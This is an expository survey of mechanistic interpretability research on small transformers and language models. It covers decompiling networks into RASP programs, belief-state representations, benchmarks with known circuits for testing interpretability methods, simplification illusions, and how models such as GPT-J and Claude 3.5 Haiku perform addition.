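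The second stage therefore removes everything the output doesn't depend on. The method cuts a connection by replacing its signal with a constant, and learns which connections it can cut while keeping the predictions close to the original. It cuts large groups of connections first, so it never has to write out all 16 million lines. It then tries to replace the remaining matrices and functions with simple ones from a library, such as "same token" or "previous position". The researchers count the program as a success if it matches the network's predictions at every scored position on at least 90% of inputs.

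Both networks that find the most frequent letter were reduced to equivalent three-line programs. Each program uses attention to compute each letter's share of the string, uses these shares as scores, and outputs the letter with the highest score. Another short program copies a string in which no token repeats. It records the previous token at each position, finds the earlier position where that record matches the current token, and outputs the token there. Researchers had already found this mechanism, called an induction head, in language models.

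### Which networks the method can decompile

Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150. They counted a network as showing length generalization if it got at least 90% of inputs with 101 to 150 tokens entirely right. For each task, they chose the network that generalized best:

| Tasks | Showed length generalization | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|
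| 8 algorithmic tasks | yes | 8 |
| 3 algorithmic tasks | no | 0 |
| 14 formal languages | yes | 9 |
| 3 formal languages | no | 0 |

The transformers failed to generalize to longer inputs on three algorithmic tasks: parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeated tokens. The parity network's accuracy fell from 94% at training lengths to 63% on the longest strings, where guessing would give about 50%. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' results.

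One of the successful networks learned the language of strings with an even number of a's and no other symbols. This language needs the same two states as parity, yet the network was perfect at every tested length. According to its program, it finds the start of the string and checks whether the current position is an even distance away. This works because every symbol is an a, so the number of a's follows from the position alone. The researchers also began each training string at a random position, so training covered all the positions. Two networks can therefore handle the same automaton by different mechanisms, one of which extends to longer strings.

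The link between length generalization and successful decompilation is less strict than the table suggests. A program had to match its network on inputs of up to 150 tokens, including lengths at which some networks behave erratically. Huang and colleagues examined six networks that were nearly perfect at training lengths but failed on longer inputs. When they required a match only up to 50 tokens, decompilation succeeded for three of the six. For the other three, it failed even at lengths where the network worked well.

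They also trained ten networks with different random starting weights for each of the eight successful algorithmic tasks. Of these 80 networks, 56 generalized and 56 could be decompiled into programs, but the two groups differed. On one task, two networks could be decompiled although none of the ten generalized. On another, all ten generalized but only seven could be decompiled.

The evidence from formal languages is weaker still. If decompilation had nothing to do with length generalization, all three languages without it would still fail about 8% of the time. Three of the nine successes also involve almost no computation, because the symbols allowed next depend on at most the current symbol.

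The repeated runs also give context for Wen and colleagues' findings. After pruning, the ten networks trained to find the most frequent letter had seven different arrangements of components, but all ten gave the same program, so networks with different components can share an algorithm. The algorithm can also change late in training. An intermediate version of one copying network matched pairs of tokens by adding two attention scores. The final version used a feedforward layer to combine three tokens at a time, but was no more accurate.

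### The depth-4 bracket program

One of the shortest programs handles a single type of bracket, with "a" for opening and "b" for closing, nested at most four deep. With only one type, the stack reduces to a number, the count of opening brackets minus the count of closing ones. The program has four lines:

1. Average all the tokens so far with equal weights. This gives the shares of "a", "b" and the marker that starts every string.
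2. Apply a function to these three shares.
3. Use the results as scores for "a", "b" and the end of the string.
4. Allow every symbol whose score is positive.

The function in line 2 allows "a" if there are fewer than four unmatched opening brackets, "b" if there is at least one, and the end if there are none. Averaging gives only shares, not counts, but the start marker appears exactly once, so its share shows how much one token is worth. The rule for "a" becomes

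$$\text{share of a} - \text{share of b} < 4 \times \text{share of the marker}.$$

| String so far | Marker | a | b | Difference between a and b | Allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aab | 1/4 | 2/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | a, b |
| aaaa | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | 4/5 | b |
| aabb | 1/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 0 | a, end |

The program ignores the order of the brackets. This causes no errors, because the network predicts after every symbol and would already have ruled out a closing bracket that came too early. Wen and colleagues had proved that equal weights are sufficient. The programs for depths 2 and 12 are more complicated and give "a" and "b" different weights.

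The depth-4 program agrees with the network on 99% of inputs, but it is not fully transparent, because the second of its four lines still contains a learned feedforward function. Huang and colleagues found no library function to replace it and inferred its rules from sample inputs. It has only a few inputs, so its behaviour is fairly easy to check. Across all their published programs, library functions replaced only 19% of the feedforward operations and about a third of the select and project operations.

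The program also suggests that the network should eventually make errors as strings get much longer, because the difference between a legal and an illegal "a" shrinks with length. One bracket makes up a quarter of a three-bracket string (counting the marker) but less than 1% of a string with 150 brackets.

### The five failures

Five networks generalized perfectly to every tested length but could not be decompiled. Their languages were:

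- strings of 0s and 1s without three 0s in a row;
- brackets nested at most three deep;
- strings of a's whose length is a multiple of four;
- repetitions of "abab";
- strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which the last symbol other than 2 is a 0.

All five failed at the step that replaces layer normalization with a fixed linear operation. The replacement changed their predictions so much that the program no longer matched the network.

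The depth-3 brackets are the most informative case. The method succeeded at depths 2, 4 and 12, so a short program for depth 3 almost certainly exists. The failed decompilation does not show whether the network uses such a program but relies on layer normalization for part of the computation, for example to enlarge the differences that shrink as the string grows, or uses some other mechanism.

Theory predicts that a closely related form of RASP cannot express the last language on the list, yet the network scored perfectly on it. Huang and colleagues suggest that the test may have been easy, since they did not design especially hard strings for this language.

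They also tried pruning while keeping the original layer normalization. Most of the networks that had failed still needed a large share of their connections, so the linear approximation is probably not the only obstacle. Huang and colleagues treat failures on networks without length generalization as a finding about those networks. The five failures on perfect networks weaken that interpretation, because the method can also fail on a network that has solved the task.

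### Beliefs about hidden states

In all these languages, the string so far determines the state exactly. In a hidden Markov process, the state changes at random and an observer sees only the tokens the process produces. The best predictor therefore tracks the probability of each state. Together, these probabilities are called its belief state.

Let the row vector $\eta$ hold these probabilities, and let entry $(i,j)$ of the matrix $T^{(x)}$ be the probability that the process in state $i$ produces token $x$ and moves to state $j$. After seeing $x$, the new belief is

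$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The denominator is the probability of seeing $x$, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, illustrate this with a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. Its three hidden states record which of these comes next. An observer who starts in the middle of the sequence might see the following:

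| Tokens seen | 0 is next | 1 is next | Random bit is next | Probability that the next token is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 101 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

After "101", the observer knows the state for certain. The beliefs in the first, third and fourth rows give the same probability for the next token but different predictions for what follows it. Keeping these beliefs distinct still helps a network trained only to predict the next token, because the differences matter when it predicts later tokens.

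With three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. The process determines which points can occur, so researchers can calculate their arrangement before training a network.

Shai and colleagues tested this with Mess3, a process with three hidden states and three tokens, whose possible beliefs form a fractal. They trained a transformer on its output and used linear regression to predict the correct belief from the 64 numbers in the final residual stream. The predicted points closely reproduced the fractal, which emerged gradually during training. It was still clear when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle, so having 64 numbers to fit was not enough by itself to produce the fractal.

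But a network trained on Mess3 could show much the same fractal even if it represented only its next-token prediction. Next-token probabilities are weighted sums of the belief probabilities, and in this process two beliefs that are far apart also give very different predictions.

A second process avoids this problem. It produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they don't. It has 36 possible belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. A linear map could not recover the beliefs from the last layer alone, but it recovered them well from all the layers together. Distances in the network's representation closely followed distances between the correct beliefs ($R^2$ = 0.95) but not distances between next-token predictions ($R^2$ = 0.31). The network therefore represents more than it needs to predict the next token. According to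 Shai and colleagues, the last layer did poorly because it only has to predict the next token, so it can drop distinctions that matter later.

These results come from readouts, not interventions, and the controls don't include the kind of baseline Garg proposed for Othello. A belief depends most on the last few tokens, so a linear readout of those tokens alone might recover part of the shape.

### How attention builds a belief

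The belief formula processes one token at a time and uses each result in the next step. A transformer with few layers cannot do this over a long sequence. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) examines what attention can do instead, using a family of hidden Markov processes simple enough to analyse mathematically. It adapts the equations for ideal prediction to the limits of attention.

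In the resulting account, attention updates the belief in parallel. According to Cao and colleagues' summary for Mess3, each earlier token contributes a small correction, and the attention blocks add these corrections to form a point in the fractal. The sum only partly matches the ideal update, in which each token's effect depends on the belief before it. Piotrowski and colleagues therefore call the process constrained belief updating.

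Their theory predicts the attention pattern, the vectors that represent the tokens, and the vectors that the attention heads add to the residual stream, and the trained networks matched these predictions in detail. This is better evidence about mechanism than a successful regression, because a network could contain the correct beliefs without computing them this way. Like the Fourier account of modular addition, the theory derives specific properties of the weights from a proposed algorithm. It also explains how a network can approximate a step-by-step calculation without doing the steps in order, though so far only for processes chosen for their tractable mathematics.

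## Using models with known answers to test interpretability methods

Decompilation failed on five networks that had solved their tasks, so an interpretability method can fail because of its own limitations. Such a failure is hard to notice on a large language model because nobody knows what the right explanation is. With small models, researchers can sometimes establish the right explanation in advance and check whether a method finds it.

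### Board positions as an answer key

A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation $x$ as a weighted sum of learned directions $d_i$:

$$x \approx \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i + b .$$

Training keeps most of the strengths $f_i(x)$ at zero for any one input. Researchers call each direction with its strength a feature, and hope it stands for something a person can recognise. For models trained on text, they usually judge this by reading the passages that activate the feature. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) replaced this judgement with a calculation. They trained autoencoders with 4,096 or 8,192 features on layer-6 activations from Othello-GPT and from Karvonen's chess network, and compared the features with properties that a program can check, such as "a knight is on f3".

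Both of their metrics use the F1 score, which combines precision (how often the property holds when the feature is active) with recall (how often the feature is active when the property holds). Coverage takes the single best feature for each property $g$ in a set $G$ and averages the results:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} \max_{i,\,t} F_1\big(f_i > t f_i^{\max};\, g\big).$$

Here a feature counts as active when it exceeds a fraction $t$ of its maximum.

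Board reconstruction measures how well the features together recover the board. Using 1,000 games, the researchers list the properties that hold at least 95% of the time when each feature is active. On another 1,000 games, they mark a property as present whenever any feature listed for it is active, then compute the F1 score of the resulting board.

Coverage can be low even for a property that the features together identify perfectly. Suppose that four features respond to a knight on f3, each in a different quarter of the positions where it stands there, and in no other positions. Each feature has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, so its F1 score is 0.4, and coverage for this property is also 0.4.

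These are the best scores for the contents of squares:

| Game and metric | Linear probe | Autoencoder, trained network | Autoencoder, random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Chess, reconstruction | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Othello, reconstruction | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

The autoencoders recover much of the board without training on labelled positions, but less than the probes do. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) compares the methods differently on Othello and favours sparse autoencoders, because they separate compositional features while probes mainly find what helps with classification. The two conclusions are compatible, since a probe is trained to find a chosen feature and an autoencoder can find features that no one chose in advance.

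The scores also depend on leaving out easy questions. Karvonen and colleagues did not score empty squares or chess pieces still on their starting squares. When they included the unmoved pieces, the score for an autoencoder on the first layer of the chess network, where probes find very little of the board, rose from 0.01 to 0.52. Some of their strategic properties are also too easy. The reconstruction score for whether the player still has a queen was 0.97 on the trained network and 0.95 on the random one, probably because queens tend to disappear as the game goes on. The scores for whether an en passant capture is available were 0.92 and 0, which is much better evidence that the autoencoder recovers something the network learned.

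On the trained network, the autoencoder scored only 0.13 for forks and 0.20 for pins. But linear probes reached only 0.68 and 0.67, so the network may not represent these concepts linearly, or at all. The rules of chess determine whether a fork or pin is on the board, but not whether the network represents it, so a low score can result from the network's representations instead of a flaw in the autoencoder.

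The metrics could still distinguish autoencoders that looked equally good on the usual measures of sparsity and of how well the network predicts from the reconstructed activations. Those with 8,192 features scored better than those with 4,096. Karvonen and colleagues also introduced p-annealing, a training method whose penalty gradually comes closer to counting the active features. It clearly improved coverage over standard training and roughly matched the coverage of gated autoencoders, which need 50% more computation to run.

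### Why an earlier experiment found so few features

An earlier experiment on Othello was much less encouraging. Linear probes could detect 180 square states (empty, "mine" or "yours") well, but individual autoencoder features could do so for only 9 of them, and those 9 features only separated empty squares from filled ones. Using other layers and a less restricted autoencoder raised the total to 33, which *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models* contrasts with the newer results.

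That post attributes the difference to the metric. The earlier experiment required one feature to identify a square's state in nearly all positions, while board reconstruction accepts features that are precise but often inactive. The scores above support this explanation, because even the better-trained Othello autoencoders reach only 0.52 when a single feature must identify each property.

The sparsity penalty discourages having many features active at once, which is a reason to expect features that represent groups of discs. Late in an Othello game, about 50 squares are filled, so one feature per disc would mean about 50 active features. Features for common groups of discs can describe the same board with fewer. The earlier experiment found a feature that responded when the five squares from F2 to F6 were all white. When this feature is active, each of the five squares is white, but it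 is a poor detector for any one of them because that square can be white when the others are not.

Training may account for part of the gap too. The earlier autoencoder had 1,024 features, and the Othello network it was trained on still made illegal predictions 5% of the time. The weak network is probably not the main cause, since another team reported very similar results on the original Othello-GPT. Scoring both sets of autoencoders with both metrics would separate the remaining explanations. The published figures are not enough, partly because the nine detectors of empty squares would add nothing to Karvonen and colleagues' scores.

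### Compiling a program into a transformer

Board games provide the correct state but not the steps by which a network computes it. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, supply those steps by writing the mechanism first. Their compiler turns a program in RASP, the language that Huang and colleagues used for decompilation, into transformer weights:

1. It draws a graph of the program's operations and works out which values each variable can take.
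2. It turns each element-wise operation into a feedforward block and each select-aggregate pair into an attention head.
3. It assigns these blocks to layers so that every variable is ready before another block needs it.
4. It gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream and writes the weights.

One of their programs computes the share of tokens so far that are "x". The compiled network has a residual stream of 14 numbers, 12 of which hold the input. The first feedforward layer writes a variable that marks each x, and the second attention layer averages it over the current and earlier positions:

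| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it an x? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Share of x so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

A method that claims to find where a network stores a variable should find both of these in the right places.

In compiled networks, most weights are zero and no two variables share a direction. To make these networks more realistic, Lindner and colleagues trained a matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions, while keeping all other weights fixed. The network above worked essentially as well with 6 dimensions as with 14.

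A compressed network also sorted numbers nearly perfectly, but its layer outputs no longer matched those of the compiled network (their average cosine similarity stayed around 0.8). The compiled network represents each number's target position using a separate dimension for each possible position, while the compressed one seems to store it as a single quantity. Even this limited amount of training changed the mechanism, so the original program no longer described exactly how the network worked.

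### Training a network to follow a given circuit

In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) tried to build models with more natural weights whose mechanisms were still known. Their benchmark contains 86 transformers. The target is a Tracr program for 85 of them and, for the last, a simplified version of a circuit that other researchers had found in GPT-2 for choosing which of two names should complete a sentence.

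The researchers assign each step of the program to a component of a new transformer, then train the transformer by swapping activations between inputs. Suppose one component should mark every x. While the network processes "xaaa", the researchers replace that component's activations with those from "aaxx". If the component works as intended, the output, which gives the fraction of x's so far at each position, must change from 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 to 0, 0, 1/3, 1/2, as it would in the program. Training penalises any difference from the program's output.

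Training with these swaps alone still allows components without an assigned step to influence the answer, and they often did in the networks Gupta and colleagues trained this way. The team therefore added a second penalty, which applies whenever swapping an unassigned component's activations changes the output. They trained the main 16 networks until both kinds of swap gave the right result on every validation example.

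They used those 16 networks to compare five circuit discovery methods, which try to find the connections responsible for a task. They scored each method by how well it ranked the true connections above the others.

| Method | How it judges a connection or component | Compared with ACDC |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | changes activations and observes the output | – |
| edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | averages gradients over several points | no significant difference |
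| subnetwork probing, connections | learns which connections to keep | significantly worse |
| subnetwork probing, components | learns which components to keep | significantly worse |
| edge attribution patching | uses a gradient at one point | significantly worse |

ACDC scores clearly higher than subnetwork probing on components ($p \approx 0.0004$). A randomly chosen ACDC score beats a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74% of the time. An earlier comparison, which relied mostly on circuits worked out by hand, found no clear difference between the two methods. Gupta and colleagues go too far in concluding that integrated gradients are as good as ACDC, since 16 networks may be too few to reveal a moderate difference.

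A network forced to follow a circuit may also differ from an ordinarily trained one. Gupta and colleagues offer some evidence against this. In their example, the weights have nearly the same distribution as those of an ordinarily trained network, whereas the distribution of Tracr's weights is very different. Their networks also resembled ordinary ones more closely than Tracr's did in how accuracy changed when the researchers removed the components that ACDC rejected.

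But they also found that the gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfection on the swaps. Small gradients could put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage and so distort the ranking. And when they set activations to zero instead of swapping them, some components outside the circuit did affect the output. They note that setting activations to zero is an unreliable test, but the result may also mean that the intended circuit is not the whole mechanism.

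The second penalty leaves one circuit responsible for the task and makes everything else irrelevant to it. In Othello-GPT, by contrast, several neurons with overlapping rules contributed to the label of the same square. A method could do well on InterpBench and still miss part of such a mechanism.

### Simplifications that match only on familiar inputs

Researchers often begin interpreting a network by simplifying it, for example by keeping only the main directions in its activations. If the simplified network still gives the same answers, they assume the discarded part is unimportant. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested this assumption on models trained on bracket sequences, where they could construct inputs that differ from the training data in known ways.

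Researchers trained two-layer transformers on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested at most ten levels deep. They tested the models on closing brackets that opened at least ten positions earlier. The models were perfect on nesting patterns from the training data and nearly perfect on new ones. On strings nested more than ten levels deep, their accuracy was about 75%.

The second attention layer finds the latest unmatched opening bracket by comparing vectors that encode depth. When Friedman and colleagues reduced these vectors to four dimensions, the simplified network still made almost the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns. On new patterns, its predictions differed considerably from those of the original, which were still nearly always right. Grouping the vectors into clusters and replacing each one with the centre of its cluster had a similar effect.

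The main directions seem to capture coarse facts, such as whether the depth is odd or even. These facts are often enough for easy strings, but new patterns require finer distinctions that account for little of the variation. Even with eight dimensions, the simplified network failed at depths 11 and 12 in cases the original handled correctly.

Friedman and colleagues also tested a simplification that erred in the opposite direction. They made the attention head put all its weight on the highest-scoring position instead of spreading it. The simplified model matched the original except on more deeply nested strings, where it did slightly better. Someone who studied only the simplified model would therefore have overlooked one cause of the original's errors.

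The same kind of gap appeared in four-layer transformers trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplified attention heads matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest for a head that appears to be an induction head, which copies words from earlier in the text. With 16 dimensions, the simplified network agreed with the original on 75% of repeated words in Java, but on as few as 61% in an unfamiliar language. There was no visible gap on more deeply nested Java, perhaps because real code contains other clues to which bracket comes next.

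Researchers can avoid this problem in modular addition by checking every possible input. With brackets or code, they have to choose which inputs to test, and new inputs matter most.

### The right output from a different mechanism

A replacement can also go wrong by adding something the original lacks. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) demonstrates this for transcoders. These resemble sparse autoencoders, but instead of only describing what an activation contains, they replace a layer's computation by predicting its output from its input.

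The layer in the example takes the absolute value of each input number by adding two ReLU neurons, as in the Pizza algorithm.

A transcoder trained on random inputs, most of them containing many zeros, learns almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made 5% of the inputs identical, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder now learned an extra feature for this input $p$, of the form

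$$p\;\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p\cdot x - b).$$

The feature detects $p$ and correctly outputs $p$. Its advantage is sparsity, since one active feature replaces three. But the original layer processes every number separately and has no special response to $p$.

With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, for instance, the feature correctly gives (1, 1, 1) for the input (1, 1, 1). If the third number drops to 0.7, the correct output is (1, 1, 0.7), but the feature by itself gives (0.7, 0.7, 0.7). A person reading the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the layer had memorised an example and that the three numbers affect one another.

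The Jacobian, a table of how strongly each output responds to a small change in each input, exposes the difference. These are the entries for the first three numbers at $p$, for the original layer and for the memorising feature:

$$J_{\text{layer}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{feature}} = \lambda\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

When Olah penalised differences between the Jacobians of the layer and the transcoder, the memorising feature disappeared, although some other features remained slightly distorted. Olah presents this work as preliminary and doubts that the Jacobians should match exactly in a real model, where many features share the same neurons and blur the Jacobian. The example shows that the problem can occur, but not how common it is.

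### What the results imply for large models

A ranking of methods on artificial data is useful only if it also holds on language models. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested whether this is true for sparse autoencoders. Instead of using a network, they generated activations directly as sums of 16,384 known feature directions in 768 dimensions. Some features are correlated, and some can be active only when a more general feature is. They then trained five kinds of autoencoder, with 4,096 features each, on these activations.

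Several patterns known from language models reappeared. Matryoshka autoencoders, which must also reconstruct activations from just the first part of their feature list, recovered the true features best despite reconstructing activations poorly. Matching-pursuit autoencoders, which choose features one after another, reconstructed activations well but recovered the true features poorly. JumpReLU and BatchTopK autoencoders, which researchers consider about equally good on language models, performed almost equally well here too.

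These patterns were already known, so the benchmark did not predict them. But the contrast between the Matryoshka and matching-pursuit designs persisted when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the correlations, frequencies and hierarchy, so it does not depend on one particular choice of settings.

Finer comparisons are difficult because some of the tests used on language models are unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined SAEBench, the standard set of tests for autoencoders on language models. Using synthetic data, Chanin built a perfect autoencoder from the known directions and scored it with the tests. One test trains a classifier on examples in which two concepts always occur together, then measures how well removing features eliminates the unwanted association. At its usual setting, this test ranked the perfect autoencoder below 11 of 35 trained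 ones. Another test's scores had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how closely the learned directions matched the true ones.

In the tests that removed 500 features, both scores on Gemma-2-2b, a small Google language model, fell as training continued. Chanin also trained each of four similar autoencoders from three random starting points. On many tests, a different autoencoder scored best for each starting point. The broad agreement between synthetic and natural rankings is therefore credible for very different designs, but nobody can check it for small improvements until the natural rankings are more stable.

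Whether a method that fails on a test model will also fail on language models depends on why it failed. The best autoencoder in SynthSAEBench detected features with an F1 score of about 0.88, while classifiers trained on labels averaged 0.974. Language models probably contain overlapping and correlated features too, along with complications that the synthetic data lack, so there is little reason to expect autoencoders to do better there. Edge attribution patching, by contrast, may have done poorly on InterpBench because the special training produced tiny gradients. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on their small networks will also fail on the most advanced language models, but their own observation about gradients weakens that argument.

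The bracket and absolute-value examples refute the general rule that a replacement with the same outputs must work in the same way. One counterexample is enough, whatever the size of the model, but small examples cannot show how often the rule fails in large models.

Passing such a test is usually weaker evidence about a method than failing it. Lindner and colleagues call success on compiled models a "minimum bar", and each InterpBench network performs a single task, whereas the same parts of a language model serve many. A pass is stronger evidence when the test includes inputs unlike those used to produce the explanation, because the simplified bracket networks stopped matching the original on such inputs.

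## Arithmetic in large language models compared with the small models

Addition allows the most direct comparison between small networks and language models because researchers have looked for the mechanism in both. If language models add the way small modular-addition networks do, they should use something like the Clock algorithm, which adds angles on circles at several frequencies.

Large language models do ordinary addition, which doesn't wrap around as modular addition does. They must answer 120 for 60 + 60, while addition modulo 100 gives 20. They may also split numbers into several tokens. Llama 3 has one token for each number from 0 to 999, but Gemma 2 uses a separate token for each digit. Language models also learn addition from ordinary text, as one skill among many.

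### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for the Clock algorithm in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, three open models with six to eight billion parameters. They used all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J gets 80.5% of them right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%.

In GPT-J's early activations, they found waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, and a direction along which the numbers from 0 to 99 lie almost in a straight line. They combined these into one formula for the activation at the number $a$:

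$$h(a) \approx C\,\big[\,a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\,\big],$$

where $C$ is a fitted matrix and $T$ is the period, the number of steps in one full circle. A point that circles while moving steadily along a line traces a helix, so they call this a generalized helix.

To test whether the model uses the helix, they gave it a sum with a different first number, $a' + b$. They then replaced the activation at $a'$ with the formula's value for $a$ and measured how far the logit of $a + b$ rose. These are the results for GPT-J at the layer where each replacement worked best:

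| Replacement | Rise in the logit of $a+b$ |
|---|---|
| the real activation for $a$ | 8.34 |
| helix | 7.21 |
| circles without the line | 6.83 |
| the nine main directions of the activations | 6.13 |
| polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix recovers 86% of the full effect. It also works for numbers left out of the fitting but fails when the numbers are shuffled first, so the formula cannot fit arbitrary data. It does worse than the nine main directions on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and simple equations, which suggests that the model represents numbers with more than a helix.

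At the equals sign, a helix for $a + b$ fits the activations well. Kantamneni and Tegmark assign the work in GPT-J to these components:

1. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the equals sign.
2. Feedforward layers 14 to 18 build the helix for $a + b$.
3. Feedforward layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for the possible answers.

About 1% of GPT-J's neurons are enough for it to answer 80% of the prompts. When the researchers replaced these neurons' inputs with fitted combinations of linear and periodic functions of $a$, $b$ and $a+b$, the model kept roughly three-quarters of that performance.

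The second step, which would identify the Clock, remains unexplained. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses the trigonometric identities for adding angles, but they could not isolate that computation. Finding the angle of $a + b$ shows that the model has added the numbers, but not that it used the Clock, because the Pizza algorithm produces the same angle by a different method. The helix for $a + b$ accounts for less of the effect in Llama 3.1 8B, perhaps because its neurons work differently.

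GPT-J's mistakes fit the circles well. When it gives a wrong number, the answer is 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. The Clock's scores for 36 + 59 show why, if all four circles have equal weight:

| Candidate | Periods 2, 5 and 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **95** | **3.00** | **1.00** | **4.00** |
| 94 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 90 | −1.00 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 85 | 3.00 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
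| 195 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

An answer that is off by 10 scores only slightly lower on the largest circle. The numbers 95 and 195 fall at the same point on every circle, so the model also needs the line or a wave with a longer period to tell them apart.

A forgotten carry could also make an answer 10 too low. But these errors were not significantly more common when the last digits added up to more than 10, so Kantamneni and Tegmark rejected this explanation. Carries may matter more when a model writes its answer in several parts. *The Shape of Addition* (2026), which studies multi-digit sums, treats a digit that is one too high or too low as a sign of a wrong carry.

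### Neurons that follow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many separate rules that each favour certain answers. This seems to contradict the Clock. They studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B too, along with two Llama 3 models, so a different choice of models cannot explain the disagreement.

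"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" mainly analyzes addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in Llama 3 8B. The researchers identified the important components by swapping in activations from other prompts, then fixed the activations of all other components at their averages. The remaining circuit kept 96% of the correct answer's logit, measured relative to the highest logit. In each of the later feedforward layers, 200 neurons, or about 1.5% of the layer, were enough to keep this score high. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were not important for the other three.

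To find out what a neuron does, the researchers:

1. recorded its activation for every pair of numbers;
2. multiplied this by how strongly the neuron's output favours the right answer for that pair;
3. selected the pairs with the highest values;
4. compared them with the pairs that fit a simple rule, such as "the first number is even" or "the result is between 150 and 180".

They assigned the rule to the neuron if the overlap exceeded 60%. They could assign at least one rule to 91% of the 3,200 important neurons for each operation. For 226 − 68, for example, a neuron for results between 150 and 180 slightly raises the logit of 158, and neurons with other rules raise it further.

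Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on prompts that fit the rule by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other prompts. Removing neurons for several of a prompt's rules at once lowered accuracy much more. In Pythia, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

None of these figures measures the share of accuracy that the rules explain. The 96% is for the whole circuit, including anything its neurons do that the rules don't describe, and the 91% is a percentage of neurons. The ablations show that the neurons matter most where their rules apply. But Nikankin and colleagues did not replace the neurons with their rules in these experiments, so the rules might miss much of what the neurons contribute. Singh and colleagues did make this kind of replacement in Othello-GPT, using decision trees.

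The researchers also compared prompts that the model answered correctly with prompts that it answered incorrectly. The prompts it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total. A missing rule is therefore not the usual cause of an error.

### Working through 36 + 59

A third account comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. Researchers replaced its feedforward layers with a kind of transcoder and traced which features influenced the answer to 36 + 59. They found two main paths that run in parallel:

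| Stage | Approximate size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| inputs | about 36, about 59 | ends in 6, ends in 9 |
| combination | about 36 plus about 60 | ends in 6 plus ends in 9 |
| result | about 92 | ends in 5 |

The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, and the next nearest is 85, so the size path only has to be accurate to within about 5. The model doesn't need a separate carrying step because the approximate size determines the tens digit.

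The features in the middle row work like entries in an addition table. The model needs them because a feature adds up its inputs before deciding whether to activate. If $f(x, y)$ is the total input that a feature receives from the numbers $x$ and $y$, then

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4).$$

A feature that responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. The model therefore cannot compute a general feature for "the sum is 5" in one step and must first compute features for particular combinations.

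A transcoder can learn shortcuts that the original layer lacks, as Olah's absolute-value example showed, so interventions on the original model are important evidence. When the researchers reversed the features for "ends in 6", the last-digit path weakened but the size path stayed mostly intact. The answer became 98, with the correct tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Reversing "ends in 9" gave 91, although a last digit from 6 + 6 would have made it 92. The two paths are clearly separable, but this account doesn't predict every result.

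The table entry for 6 and 9 is also active in text that contains no explicit sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the year 1995, which is 1959 plus the volume number. When the researchers replaced this entry with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. A network trained only on addition never has to work out from context which numbers to add.

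### Whether the three accounts conflict

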